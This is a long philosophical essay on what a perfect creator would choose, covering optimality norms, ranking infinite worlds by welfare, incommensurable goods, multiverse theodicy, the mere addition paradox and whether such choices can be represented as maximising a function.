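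Rubio avoids the problem by agreeing with Marilyn Adams that no norms of morality or rationality restrict what God may create. God can still have reasons for what he does, but no reason obliges him. Rubio accepts that God could then create arbitrarily bad worlds. If God leaves some events to chance, no gamble is too risky for him either. This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know what a perfect agent would do, because the agent's goodness would no longer rule out a world of nothing but misery.

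Rubio's exemption also has to be broader than it may look. Denying that any world is off limits to God would be enough to answer the longer argument, but the shorter argument doesn't depend on any world being off limits. To answer that one, Rubio must exempt God from No Worst or from Sen's α.

The alternative is to reject one of these norms for everybody. Rubio defends No Worst because the worst option has less in its favour than any other, and nobody can even defend it as better than something else. But when there are only two options, avoiding the worst is the same as choosing the best. Robert Adams thinks that a perfect agent may create World D when it could create the better World E, so he already has to reject No Worst and does not need to exempt God from every norm.

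Rubio objects that those who reject No Worst have no satisfactory replacement for it. Suppose they say that any option worth at least 77 is good enough, and that an agent who can't reach 77 must do the best it can. Rubio then imagines an agent who can choose a cheque for any amount below $77. None of these amounts is good enough and none is the largest, so the rule gives no guidance. This shows that the rule is incomplete, but the gap doesn't affect a creator who can reach the threshold.

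There is also reason to doubt that the paradox is specifically about God. Suppose someone with an infinite bank account hands a person a blank cheque. No Worst forbids her to write any given amount when the only other options are larger amounts, and Sen's α then forbids her to write it when all the options are available. So she may not write any amount, although nearly any amount would be better than leaving the cheque blank. Nobody would solve her problem by saying that she is above morality and rationality. More plausibly, No Worst or Sen's α fails when the options improve without end, and if one fails for her, it fails for God as well.

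## Whether worlds can be ranked by their welfare

In an endless series of better and better worlds, every world has a score, so the agent can tell which of any two worlds is better. But an omnipotent agent could presumably create infinitely many people, and the usual welfare functions don't give useful scores to worlds with infinitely many people. Ranking can also fail in finite worlds, because some goods may not be comparable and because different people may exist in different worlds.

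### Infinite populations

Worlds X and Y contain the same people, one for every whole number, negative as well as positive. In World X, everyone numbered 0 or above has a welfare level of 1, and everyone else has a level of 0. In World Y, everyone numbered −1 or above has a level of 1, and everyone else has a level of 0.

| Person | ... | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
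| World X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Person −1 is better off in Y than in X, and nobody is worse off, so Y is the better world according to a principle called *strong Pareto*. But Y only rearranges the welfare levels in X, giving each person the level of the person numbered one higher. The principle of *anonymity* says that such a rearrangement makes no difference to a world's value. Y would then be both better than X and exactly as good, which is impossible.

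With finitely many people, the two principles never clash in this way, because rearranging people leaves total welfare unchanged, and making someone better off and nobody worse off raises it. In the infinite case, person −1's gain changes none of the familiar functions. The total is infinite in both worlds, and the lowest level is 0 in both. The average over longer and longer stretches centred on person 0 approaches one half in both.

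*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) keeps strong Pareto and replaces anonymity with a weaker principle. Under *permutation invariance*, if one world is at least as good as another, it remains so when we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way. The principle is still a form of impartiality, because it gives nobody special treatment, and it allows Y to be better than X.

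But the weaker principle leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. Suppose infinitely many people wear red and infinitely many wear blue. In the Red World, the reds are at welfare level 1 and the blues at level 0. In the Blue World, the levels are reversed. A third world, Blue Without Zoe, is the same as the Blue World except that Zoe, one of the blues, is at level 0.

1. If the Red World were better than the Blue World, we could swap reds and blues in both, and the Blue World would then be better than the Red World. So neither is better.
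2. By pairing the reds with all the blues except Zoe, we can show in the same way that neither the Red World nor Blue Without Zoe is better than the other.
3. If we could rank every pair of worlds, the Red World would therefore be exactly as good as each of the other two, and they would be as good as each other.
4. But by strong Pareto, the Blue World is better than Blue Without Zoe.
5. Therefore we cannot rank every pair.

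A welfare function gives every world a score, so it ranks every pair of worlds. Therefore, no welfare function satisfies both principles when populations can be infinite. This rules out the average and maximin as well as the total. A perfect agent could still rank some worlds, such as X and Y, but not by giving each of them a number.

A welfare function may still be possible if it has to meet weaker conditions. *Weak Pareto* requires only that a world is better if everyone in it is better off. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) prove that a function can satisfy both anonymity and a slightly stronger version of this principle exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no series ordered like the negative and positive integers, with no lowest or highest member. The levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on meet this condition, but the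 fractions between 0 and 1 do not, because they include the series ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ....

Maximin helps to explain why the possible welfare levels matter. If they are whole numbers from 0 upwards, somebody is always at the lowest level, and raising everyone's welfare raises that level. But suppose people live at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Doubling everyone's welfare still leaves levels arbitrarily close to 0, so maximin gives both worlds the same value even though everyone is better off in the second.

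Welfare seems to vary continuously, and if it does, the result counts against such functions. Even if welfare comes in steps, Dubey and Laguzzi's function gives the same score to any two worlds that differ only by a rearrangement. It therefore scores X and Y equally, and an agent who used it would have no reason to help person −1.

### Comparing worlds part by part

Philosophers have also tried to rank infinite worlds without comparing totals. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan compare worlds location by location. If one world has welfare levels 2, 1, 1, 1, ... and another has 1, 1, 1, 1, ..., both totals are infinite, but the first world is ahead by 1 in every finite stretch that includes the first location. Vallentyne and Kagan therefore conclude that the first world is better.

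How two worlds rank can depend on whether we compare their welfare by person, by time or by something else. In *Infinite Value and the Best of All Possible Worlds*, Climenhaga (2018) imagines that God creates one person each day, who lives for that day at welfare level 1. God could instead create the same people two at a time. Each day would then contain twice as much welfare, but nobody would be any better off, so Climenhaga denies that the second world is better.

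He also reports an example from James Cain, in which infinitely many people are spread through space and a sphere expands forever, with everyone inside it happy and everyone outside unhappy. At any moment the unhappy people far outnumber the happy ones, yet each person is unhappy for only a limited time and then happy forever. Cain thinks we should prefer this to an expanding sphere of misery, which suggests that we should compare people's lives rather than moments.

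Rubio's *In Defense of No Best World* compares two worlds by subtracting each person's welfare in one from their welfare in the other and adding up the differences. Anyone missing from a world counts as having a welfare level of 0 there. Suppose that infinitely many people, including Raul, live at level 10. If God replaces Raul with Lora and Terrence, also at level 10, the differences are −10, +10 and +10, so the new world is better by 10.

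This works well when two worlds share most of their people, but a creator can choose between worlds that share nobody. Suppose that infinitely many people live at level 9 in one world and infinitely many others live at level 10 in another. Rubio's method gives an endless list of −9s and +10s. The running total rises without limit if we take them alternately, but falls without limit if we take two −9s for every +10. Since we have no reason to prefer either order, we can't use the method to decide which world is better. The average and maximin both favour the second world, as most people would, but neither reflects person −1's gain.

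### Whether creation is infinitely good

Climenhaga uses these difficulties to defend belief in God. Critics argue that God would not create a world if he could create a better one, and that he could have created a better one than this. Climenhaga challenges the second claim:

1. If God exists, he never stops creating people.
2. Everyone he creates lives for ever and eventually enjoys full communion with God, the highest good there is.
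3. So the world contains infinitely many lives, each of them infinitely good.
4. God could not clearly have improved such a world by adding creatures, adding species or reducing suffering.
5. So if God exists, we have no good reason to think that he could have created a better world.

He supports the first step by observing that whatever reason God had to create anyone, such as love or a desire for companionship, would still apply after God had created 100 billion people. He recognises that many believers will reject some of his assumptions, particularly that everyone is saved. But he thinks critics who say that God could have added happy people or reduced suffering should grant these assumptions, because those critics already suppose that God has reason to do such things.

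If the assumptions are true, total, average and minimum welfare are all infinite, and everyone fares equally well. The world could not then score higher on any of the usual welfare functions.

To defend step 4, Climenhaga considers what it would mean for God to create more people. If a person's genetic code determines who they are, there are only as many possible people as there are whole numbers, and God could create them all and have nobody left to add. If God's future choices are open, there may be no definite list of people to which God could add anyone.

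Removing a toothache would not raise the value of a life that is already infinitely good. In a world that lasts forever, preventing one evil might also change infinitely many later events, including how God reconciles people with each other, so that the world with the evil and the world without it could not be compared.

Rubio replies with the example of Clarence, who eats a strawberry on his first birthday and then forgets it. In one world the strawberry tastes mediocre, and in another God makes it taste wonderful. Everything else is the same, including Clarence's infinitely good afterlife. The second world is surely better. Rubio represents the improvement with surreal numbers, a number system in which adding 1 to an infinite number gives a larger one.

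The example works because a world is surpassable if even one world is better. Climenhaga could say that the taste would have effects forever, but he would then have to explain why an omnipotent God could not prevent them.

Without a method like Rubio's, infinitely good worlds would tie even when the differences between them matter far more than a strawberry. A world where everyone endures a million years of pain before reaching heaven would tie with one where heaven begins at once. Koons leans towards accepting such ties. He grants that a world with all the goods of another and some more seems better, but if we can pair the goods of the two worlds one to one, it also seems reasonable not to prefer either. He suggests that improving an infinitely good world at one point may not change its total value, so the actual world's apparent flaws would not show that its creator was defective.

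Marshall Naylor goes further and, like Mark Johnston, holds that every world containing God is equally unsurpassable. In *Rescuing the (Open) Theistic Multiverse Against Two Recent Challenges*, Lougheed and Blank reply by comparing a world that contains only rabbits with needles in their eyes to one that contains only happy rabbits. Anyone who finds the second world obviously better has a reason to reject Naylor's account, and the same intuition counts against Koons's ties.

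Climenhaga concludes that the aim of maximising value leaves God's choice largely open, so God must have other kinds of reasons. If so, maximising can't explain why a perfect agent would make one infinitely good world and not another. Climenhaga does not claim to have solved the problem of evil, and he leaves it mysterious why God allows suffering.

### Goods that cannot be compared

Koons thinks God's options may not all be rankable by value, even if nothing is infinite. Suppose God could create a happy human, a slightly less happy one or an earthworm. Creating the happier human is better than creating the other human, but Koons thinks creating the earthworm may be incommensurable with creating either human.

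No numerical scores can represent this. If the earthworm scored the same as the happier human, it would score higher than the less happy one, and creating it would be the better act. If it scored anything else, it would be either better or worse than the happier human. Koons therefore proposes that God's acts have only a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs have a ranking and others do not. Many acts can then count as best, in the sense that no available alternative is better. He argues:

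1. God's acts are often incommensurable with their alternatives.
2. Each of God's acts of creating and sustaining things in the actual world is plausibly a best act.
3. A collection of best acts is a best collection, as long as the world is not a whole with a value of its own.
4. Therefore the actual world is a best creation.

Koons expects most resistance to the second step, because it seems obvious that sustaining a child in pain is worse than sustaining the same child without pain. He answers that removing the pain might violate a law of nature, which he thinks has value in itself, or break God's commitment not to intervene. The two acts would then be incommensurable. This answer depends on his account of God's commitments, so incommensurability doesn't give an independent reason to accept that account.

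The third step is also doubtful. Suppose that beauty and welfare are incommensurable and that an agent makes two choices.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 unit of beauty | 5 units of welfare |
| Second | 5 units of beauty | 1 unit of welfare |

Neither option is better than the other in either choice, so the agent may take 1 unit of beauty and then 1 unit of welfare, even though it could have had 5 units of each. It would have chosen a best act each time without ending up with a best pair. Koons says that reasoning from parts to wholes is safe for a mere collection, but it fails here, where the whole is only a collection. An agent with only a partial ordering would need to consider its choices together to avoid this kind of loss.

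If welfare is incommensurable with beauty or natural order, we can still rank worlds by welfare, but we can't infer from that ranking which world is better overall. If two lives can be incommensurable in welfare, however, we can't assign each person a welfare level, so we can't define a welfare function on those levels.

Koons gives Helen Keller as an example of this more serious kind. Keller, an American writer who was deaf and blind from early childhood, came to value things in her life that depended on her disabilities. Koons thinks her adult life was neither better nor worse than a life with sight and hearing, nor exactly as good. He would still want a parent to cure a deaf and blind child at once. The cure clearly makes the child better off in the short term, and he thinks this benefit decides the choice if the long-term results are incommensurable.

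If Koons is right, incommensurability does not excuse God for allowing a creature he loves to suffer, because the suffering is clearly bad for the creature in the short term. Koons accepts this and appeals to God's commitments to explain why God does not intervene. Koons thinks incommensurability is more useful for answering the objection that the world God made is inferior as a whole.

### Creating every universe worth creating

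Several writers, including the philosophers Donald Turner and Klaas Kraay and the physicist Don Page, have tried to avoid the need for God to choose among good universes by supposing that God creates them all. A universe here is a region of space and time cut off from every other such region. A world that contains many universes is called a multiverse.

Kraay argues that the best possible world is the multiverse that contains all and only the universes worth creating. Any other world must be worse, because it either lacks a universe worth creating or includes one that isn't. In *Scientific and Philosophical Challenges to Theism*, Page (2008) compares universes with people: he thinks it better that he exists even though he has hurt others, and likewise God may create a universe with evil in it as long as it contains more good than evil. Page considers this the best solution to the problem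 of evil so far, although he thinks it doesn't explain the great elegance of our universe's laws.

Pittard (2023), in *The Skeptical Challenge of the Theistic Multiverse*, finds the central idea in Augustine. If God could create only one universe, we could ask why he didn't make a better one than ours. But if he can create any number, he may have made the better one too, so we should ask only whether adding ours improves the whole. Suppose a fawn burns slowly to death in one universe, while in another, otherwise similar universe God prevents it from feeling pain. A creator limited to one universe would have reason to choose the second, but a creator without that limit could make both.

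Bradley Monton objects that God would do better to make a second copy of the better universe instead. Pittard replies that God can do both. Similarly, nobody should criticise a man for smiling at a toddler on the grounds that he could have given money to an orphanage, since he can easily do both.

Pittard's reply is less convincing in the case of the fawn, because God can create two universes but can't give one fawn two separate lives. If this fawn could have lived in the universe without pain, God has chosen the worse life for it, and the existence of a happier fawn elsewhere does not help it. Pittard would need to show either that the fawn could have existed only in the universe where it suffers or that God may treat the fawn as one more addition to the total.

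The lower standard also creates a problem about knowledge. According to Pittard, it might allow God to create many universes that are good overall but whose inhabitants are radically mistaken about their situation. If such universes are at least as common as those whose inhabitants are not, believers need a reason to think that their own universe is not deceptive. One answer Pittard considers is that God excludes deceptive universes because he wants true friendship with creatures.

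### How many copies

Rubio argues that Kraay's multiverse can't exist. He begins with two possible universes that may both be worth creating. In ours, Barack Obama won the presidency in 2008 and not in 2004. In the other, he won in 2004 and not in 2008. The same man can't live in both. Kraay could reply that God creates duplicates, with a different person playing Obama's part in the second universe. But if God can create one duplicate, he can create two, or infinitely many.

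Infinite collections also come in different sizes. Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more subsets than members, so no size is the largest. However many copies of a good universe God creates, there is therefore a larger number that he could have created. Kraay might say that the best multiverse has more copies than any number, but Rubio argues that this leads to a contradiction:

1. If there were that many copies, we could pair copies with all the sizes that infinite collections can have.
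2. On a plausible version of set theory, everything that is not itself a set belongs to a single set, so the copies would too.
3. The sizes would then form a set as well, and there would be a largest size.
4. By Cantor's theorem, there is no largest size.

Kraay denies that universes can have exact duplicates. Rubio replies that slight variations would cause the same problem. For each infinite number, there could be a universe like ours in which a mathematician has that number as a favourite, and it would be hard to argue that a favourite number makes a universe unfit for creation.

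The objection applies to ranking worlds by total welfare, because every extra copy of a good universe adds to the total. It does not apply to ranking them by average welfare or by maximin, since adding copies of equally good universes changes neither value. An agent who used either of these rankings would have no reason to create all the good universes.

Free creatures create another difficulty for the multiverse, because even God may not know in advance how a universe will turn out. Lougheed and Blank defend Blank's proposal that God creates only universes that will be good enough whatever their inhabitants do, including some that he can rescue if they go badly. This guarantees that God creates no bad universe, but it also excludes universes that could have gone badly but would have gone well. The resulting multiverse may therefore not be the best one.

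### The mere addition paradox

The proposal also assumes that adding a worthwhile universe always makes the world better. Li and Saad (2023), in *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, argue that this assumption leads to a version of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. In the original version, we start with a small, very happy population and repeatedly make two apparent improvements. We add people whose lives are worth living, and then we give everyone the same welfare, slightly above the previous average.

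| Stage | Welfare levels | Total | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Add people | 10 at 100 and 10 at 1 | 1,010 | 50.5 | 1 |
| Make equal | 20 at 51 | 1,020 | 51 | 51 |
| Add people | 20 at 51 and 20 at 1 | 1,040 | 26 | 1 |
| Make equal | 40 at 27 | 1,080 | 27 | 27 |

The first world has ten people at welfare level 100. Each round adds people with good lives, which harms nobody, and then makes everyone equal, which raises both the total and the average. After seven rounds there are 1,280 people at level 3, with a total of 3,840. If each step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, this world is better than the first. Parfit called a conclusion of this kind repugnant.

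If worlds are ranked by total welfare, every step is acceptable, so the conclusion follows. Ranking them by average welfare or by maximin rules out the first addition, because it lowers the average from 100 to 50.5 and the lowest level from 100 to 1. These rankings avoid this paradox, but only by treating the creation of people with worthwhile lives as a change for the worse.

Li and Saad apply the same argument to universes. Suppose that ten unsurpassable universes are worth 100 each and that ours is worth 10. If adding a worthwhile universe is always an improvement, adding ours makes the world better. Eleven universes worth 92 each would be better still, since their total is 1,012 instead of 1,010. If we repeat these two steps, raising the total as little as possible each time, we reach a world of about 900 universes worth little more than 11 each. Each could contain wars, genocides and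 famines as bad as ours, with one fewer small evil. It is hard to believe that this world is better than ten universes where everyone flourishes.

Li and Saad conclude that adding a worthwhile universe must sometimes make a world worse. They then argue that God would not create the full multiverse, which they call M. Let S be a world that contains only worthwhile universes, f a further set of worthwhile universes that would make S worse, and M − f the multiverse without f. Their argument uses two principles. The first is that if adding some universes makes one world worse, then adding them to any world that is equally good or better, or failing to remove them from it, makes that world worse too. The second is that God never includes universes that make the world worse.

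1. If S is not better than M − f, then adding f makes M − f worse too. So f makes M worse.
2. If S is better than M − f and M is worse than M − f, then f again makes M worse.
3. If S is better than M − f and M is not worse than M − f, the universes in M − f that are missing from S make M − f worse. M is at least as good as M − f, so they make M worse as well.

In every case M contains universes that make it worse, so God would not create it.

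The first principle is plausible for many things. For example, spoiled vegetables that ruin one pizza would also ruin a better one. But how much a part contributes can depend on the other parts. Chocolate might ruin a pizza with tomato sauce but improve one without it. Li and Saad consider several ways one universe might affect how much another contributes, such as through equality, and argue that none of them rescues the multiverse.

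The argument also depends on the assumption that worlds are comparable. Case 1 relies on the inference from "S is not better than M − f" to "M − f is at least as good as S". This doesn't follow if the two worlds are incommensurable, and case 3 has the same gap. Someone who accepts Koons's partial ordering can therefore resist the proof, but would also have to give up Kraay's claim that the full multiverse is better than every other world, unless they could show that it is comparable with all of them.

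A defender of the multiverse might prefer to change the welfare function. Li and Saad argue that the usual changes don't help to explain why God created our universe:

- If the average value of universes is what matters, adding ours improves only a collection whose average is lower than ours.
- If universes add value only above a critical level, ours is either above or below it. If it is below, adding it makes nothing better. If it is above, so is every universe in the paradox, and the repugnant result returns.
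- If a world can be better only by being better for someone who exists in both worlds, creating a universe full of new people improves nothing, and no universe counts as worth creating.

Someone might also argue that a mediocre universe can't make an infinitely good multiverse worse. Li and Saad reply that, by the same reasoning, it can't make the multiverse better either, so God's wish to improve the world would not explain why he created the mediocre universe. They add that neither peace on Earth nor genocide would then change the value of such a world.

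### How many people a perfect agent would create

If God always has reason to create another happy person, we might infer from his existence that a great many people exist. Climenhaga infers that there are infinitely many over the whole of time. He also thinks every life is worth living, so he is inclined to expect God to create all possible people, if God can.

Rubio denies that God can create every possible person. Just as there is no largest possible number of universes, there is no largest possible number of people, so any world leaves some of them out. Some possible people also can't exist together. Suppose that a person could not have come from any other egg and sperm. Then someone who would have grown from the sperm that produced Casey and the egg that produced Andre can't exist alongside either of them, so even a God with unlimited power would have to choose which of these people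 to create.

The inference to a large population also depends on the welfare function, because an agent who maximised the average would have no reason to prefer a billion people at level 100 to a single person at level 100. We can't work out from a perfect agent's power and goodness alone how many people it would create.

Page raises a difficulty from the other direction, which concerns the amount of experience in the world and not the number of people. If there is an endless afterlife, nearly all experiences happen after death, so it would be surprising to find oneself having an experience before death. Let p be the probability that someone gives to an afterlife before considering this, and let f be the share of all experience that comes before death if there is one. The revised probability is

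pf / (pf + 1 − p).

Someone who was 99 per cent sure of an afterlife containing 98 times as much experience as life before death should lower their confidence to 50 per cent. If the afterlife contains infinitely more experience, then f, the fraction of experience that comes before death, is 0, and anyone who was less than certain of that afterlife should now give it a probability of zero. Page found this troubling because he had believed in an infinite afterlife. A critic could answer that a theory that implies more experience also makes it more likely that one would have any experience at all, which cancels the effect.

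Page instead suggests that each experience may have a weight, which determines how likely one is to find oneself having it. If the weights in the afterlife shrink quickly enough, an endless series of experiences can have a finite total weight, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... adds up to 1. If we also weighted the value of experiences in this way, an everlasting life whose happiness had an upper limit would have only finite value. Climenhaga could then no longer assume that everyone in heaven has an infinitely good life.

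## Whether choices that look different can still be described as maximising

An agent that passes over a better world because it loves particular people doesn't seem to be maximising anything. Someone who thinks every principled agent is a maximiser can reply that the agent's choice scores highest once the score includes love, grace or respect for a prohibition.

Tucker's leading example of an agent that doesn't maximise is easy to redescribe as one that maximises a weighted total of welfare. The agent wants the most welfare but loves Ann and Bob. It creates World D, where Ann and Bob live at level 9, and passes over World E, where Cath and Dev live at level 10. If we count each unit of Ann's or Bob's welfare twice, D scores 36 and E scores 20. The same weights fit the agent's other choices. A world with Ann and Bob at 9.5 scores 38 and beats D, while a world with two strangers at 9 scores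 only 18 and loses to E.

### Restating rival theories as maximising

Moral philosophers have tried the same approach with theories of right action. Consequentialism, in its simplest form, is the view that an act is right if no alternative has a better outcome. To *consequentialise* a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which the same acts are right according to both theories. Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) quotes a method from James Dreier (1993), which is to treat the features of an act that are relevant according to the rival theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) argues that this method works for any plausible theory.

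The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses the view that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. A consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which she breaks one. In general, we rank the outcome of each permissible act above the outcomes of the impermissible alternatives. We can't use this procedure to predict what a perfect agent would create, because we have to know which worlds the agent may create before we can rank them.

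Maximising theories can also be restated in non-maximising terms. A Kantian can adopt all of a utilitarian's verdicts by adding that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises happiness. Similarly, we could describe an agent that maximises total welfare as one that loves everybody properly, by stipulating that proper love consists in maximising total welfare. So the fact that an agent's choices can be restated as maximising is no reason to prefer that description.

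Dreier later accepted that result and argued that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, it hardly matters whether we call a perfect agent a maximiser. But theories with the same verdicts can explain them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a utilitarian with someone who thinks, like Paley, that acts are right because God wills them and that God wills the greatest happiness. Both approve of the same acts. But if they became convinced that God willed the torture of children for fun, only the follower of Paley would have to call it right.

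Similarly, the doubled weights for Ann and Bob would fit an agent's choices whether or not the agent acted out of love. Paul Hurley goes further in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022), denying that even Kantian and Aristotelian ethics have consequentialist counterparts that both reach the same verdicts and have real content.

### What a numerical score requires

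A function represents what an agent may choose if the highest-scoring options are exactly the ones it may choose. Such a function can exist only if the agent's ranking is complete, meaning that of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Koons's incommensurable acts would violate this condition.

The ranking must also be transitive. An agent that considers people one at a time can violate transitivity even if it is neither confused nor ignorant. Suppose it settles each conflict in favour of whoever has the most at stake, and that the same three people would exist in each of three worlds.

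| World | Gwen | Hal | Ivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Between P and Q, Gwen has the most at stake. She would gain 3 units from Q, while Hal would lose 1 and Ivy would lose 2, so the agent prefers Q. By the same reasoning it prefers R to Q for Hal's sake and P to R for Ivy's. No function can fit these preferences, because it would have to score Q above P, R above Q and P above R.

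If there are finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking can be described as maximising a function, because we can score each option by how many options it is at least as good as. If the options vary continuously, we need a further condition. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, state a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu that some continuous function represents any ranking that is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that a tiny change to an option never reverses a clear preference. If the function may jump, a weaker condition called *separability* is enough. It requires a possibly infinite list of options, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such that whenever one option is better than another, some option on the list ranks between them or level with one of them.

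Rankings with *lexical priority* can fail this condition. In such a ranking one consideration comes first, and another only breaks ties, as letters do in a dictionary. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, observe that no utility function captures preferences of this kind. Consider an agent that ranks two-person worlds by the level of the worse-off person and uses the other person's level only when there is a tie. No function fits its ranking:

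1. For every real number x, the agent prefers a world with levels x and x + 2 to one with levels x and x + 1. The function must therefore leave a gap between their scores.
2. If y is greater than x, both of y's worlds beat both of x's, so y's gap lies wholly above x's.
3. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps share one.
4. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than fractions.

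This agent can compare any two worlds, never contradicts itself and cares only about welfare. It just has no numerical score to maximise.

Absolute prohibitions need not cause the same trouble. S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a consequentialist could restate an absolute ban on lying by having each agent give infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this would make two lies no worse than one. But a yes-or-no prohibition doesn't need infinite values. Suppose God never intends evil and otherwise maximises total welfare, T. The quantity T/(1 + |T|) rises with T but stays between −1 and 1. If we add 2 whenever God intends no evil, every permissible act scores above 1 and every act that intends evil scores below 1. Lexical priority rules out a numerical score only when the overriding consideration comes in too many degrees, as the worse-off person's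 welfare does.

The same formula compresses every possible total into a narrow range without changing any choice among acts that intend no evil. So even if a function fits the agent's choices, we can't work out from its scores how much better one world is than another, or whether the agent adds up people's welfare when it deliberates.

### Choices from different menus

A function must also fit what the agent would choose from different sets of options, or *menus*. A guest who likes cake may think it greedy to take the largest slice. She then takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No single function fits both choices, because medium would have to score higher than small in the first case and lower in the second.

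Sen analyses people who choose under a self-imposed constraint, such as a guest who won't take the largest slice of cake. The guest first narrows the menu S to a permissible set K(S), then picks an option in K(S) to which she prefers no other. For any one menu, we can always find an "as if" preference that gives the same choices, for instance by ranking the forbidden options last. Whether one preference fits every menu depends on whether the constraint changes with the menu. A person with a nut allergy rules out the same cakes every time, so a fixed ranking with those cakes at the bottom fits their choices. The guest rules out the medium slice only when nothing larger is on offer. The blog Socioproctology (2022), which quotes Sen's analysis, objects that nobody can know the menu. That may be true of people, but an omniscient agent would know its menu.

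Brown uses consistency across menus to show that consequentialism cannot absorb every rival. He defines it generously, as the claim that there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right options on any finite menu are those that rank highest. He then proves that a theory satisfies this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: what is right on a given menu doesn't depend on who is choosing.
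- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu contains at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong on one menu, y is wrong on every menu that contains x.

Agent neutrality causes most of the difficulty for theories about people. Many of us think that Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop two other people from breaking theirs, and that Bert, choosing between the same worlds, should give priority to his own promise. *Structures of normative theories* (Dreier 1993) treats the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories as more important than the one between consequentialism and its rivals. The difficulty disappears with a single creator, because a ranking that gives special weight to God's own acts does not have to guide anyone else. Few people would say that a perfect agent could face a finite set of options that were all wrong, which leaves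 dominance as the condition that a perfect agent might break.

Brown gives an example in which an option is right if it contains at least 80 per cent of the welfare in the best available option.

| Menu (total welfare of each option) | Cut-off | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| 80, 100, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 60, 80, 100 | 80 | 80 and 100 |

When 120 is available, the agent may choose 100 but not 80. When 60 replaces 120, it may choose either 80 or 100. A single function would have to score 100 above 80 for the first menu and equal to 80 for the second.

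Brown considers it good news for consequentialism that it conflicts with some rival theories, because a theory that could agree with every rival would be empty. But this also means that redescribing a perfect agent's choices may not be enough to settle whether the agent maximises.

### Creating nothing, C and C+

Three options are enough to test whether a creator's permissions fit a single function. The agent can create nothing (N), create a good world (C), or create the same world with one person slightly happier (C+). This C is unrelated to the earlier World C.

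If the agent may choose any option from any menu, a function fits only if it gives N, C and C+ the same score. The agent then maximises this function, but it would do so whatever it chose.

Many believers would say instead that God was free not to create, but that if he creates these people, he should make any of them happier when nothing counts against it. We call the function we are looking for f.

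1. From N and C, the agent may choose either, so f(N) = f(C).
2. From N and C+, it may choose either, so f(N) = f(C+).
3. Therefore f(C) = f(C+).
4. But from C and C+, it must choose C+, so f(C+) > f(C).

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so no function fits. The permissions also violate dominance. When all three options are available, N is right and C is wrong, but C is right when N is the only alternative.

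The agent's choices are consistent. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* illustrates the same pattern with someone who prefers a slightly larger sum of money to a smaller one but can't rank saving a life against winning either. Sen thinks such judgements can be rational. On his account, an agent maximises if it chooses an option that no available option beats, even if no option is at least as good as all the others. If C+ is better than C and N is incommensurable with both, the agent must choose C+ over C but may choose either option when N is paired with C or C+. When all three are available, it may choose N or C+. A partial ranking therefore fits these permissions exactly, although no score does.

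Brown agrees that this is the right way to define maximising if some options can't be ranked against each other. But he doesn't find it attractive to define consequentialism so that rankings may be incomplete, because the permissions a ranking has to match would sometimes be the same whether two options tied or were incommensurable. In this example the permissions would differ, because if N tied with C, N would be worse than C+ and the agent could not choose it over C+. The problem returns if we add a fourth world that ties with C, since the agent would have the same permissions if that world and C were incommensurable.

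Another way to represent the agent is with two functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists rank outcomes twice, once by everybody's good and once by the good of everyone except the person acting, to explain how people can be free to sacrifice their own interests. On this view, an act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. The same approach works for a creator. Suppose C contains ten people at welfare level 5, and C+ raises one of them to 6. The two functions can be total welfare and a critical-level total that subtracts 8 from each person's level.

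| Option | Total welfare | Total after subtracting 8 per person |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 |
| C | 50 | −30 |
| C+ | 51 | −29 |

C+ scores higher than C on both total welfare and the critical-level total. N, the option of creating nothing, scores lower than both on total welfare but higher than both on the critical-level total, so the agent may choose it. An agent can therefore be guided entirely by welfare without maximising any single quantity.

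One of the two replies left to a defender of the single function is to let C's score depend on the menu, so that it drops when C+ becomes available. But if scores can change with the menu, we can give every permissible option 1 and every other option 0. Any pattern of choice will then count as maximising, as long as each menu has a permissible option.

The other reply is that if God exists necessarily and his power never changes, he only ever has one menu, which contains every world he could create. On the full menu of N, C and C+, a function that scores N and C+ at 1 and C at 0 fits. The contradiction arises only from smaller menus that God would never face. But Brown also counts menus that no agent could face, such as one in which a person chooses never to have existed. He concedes that this is unrealistic but thinks that questions about such choices still make some sense. The question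 "Would it be wrong for God to create C if C+ were the only alternative?" clearly makes sense, because it is a way of asking what his reasons are. Someone who refuses to consider it can keep the single function, but that function only lists the worlds God may create.

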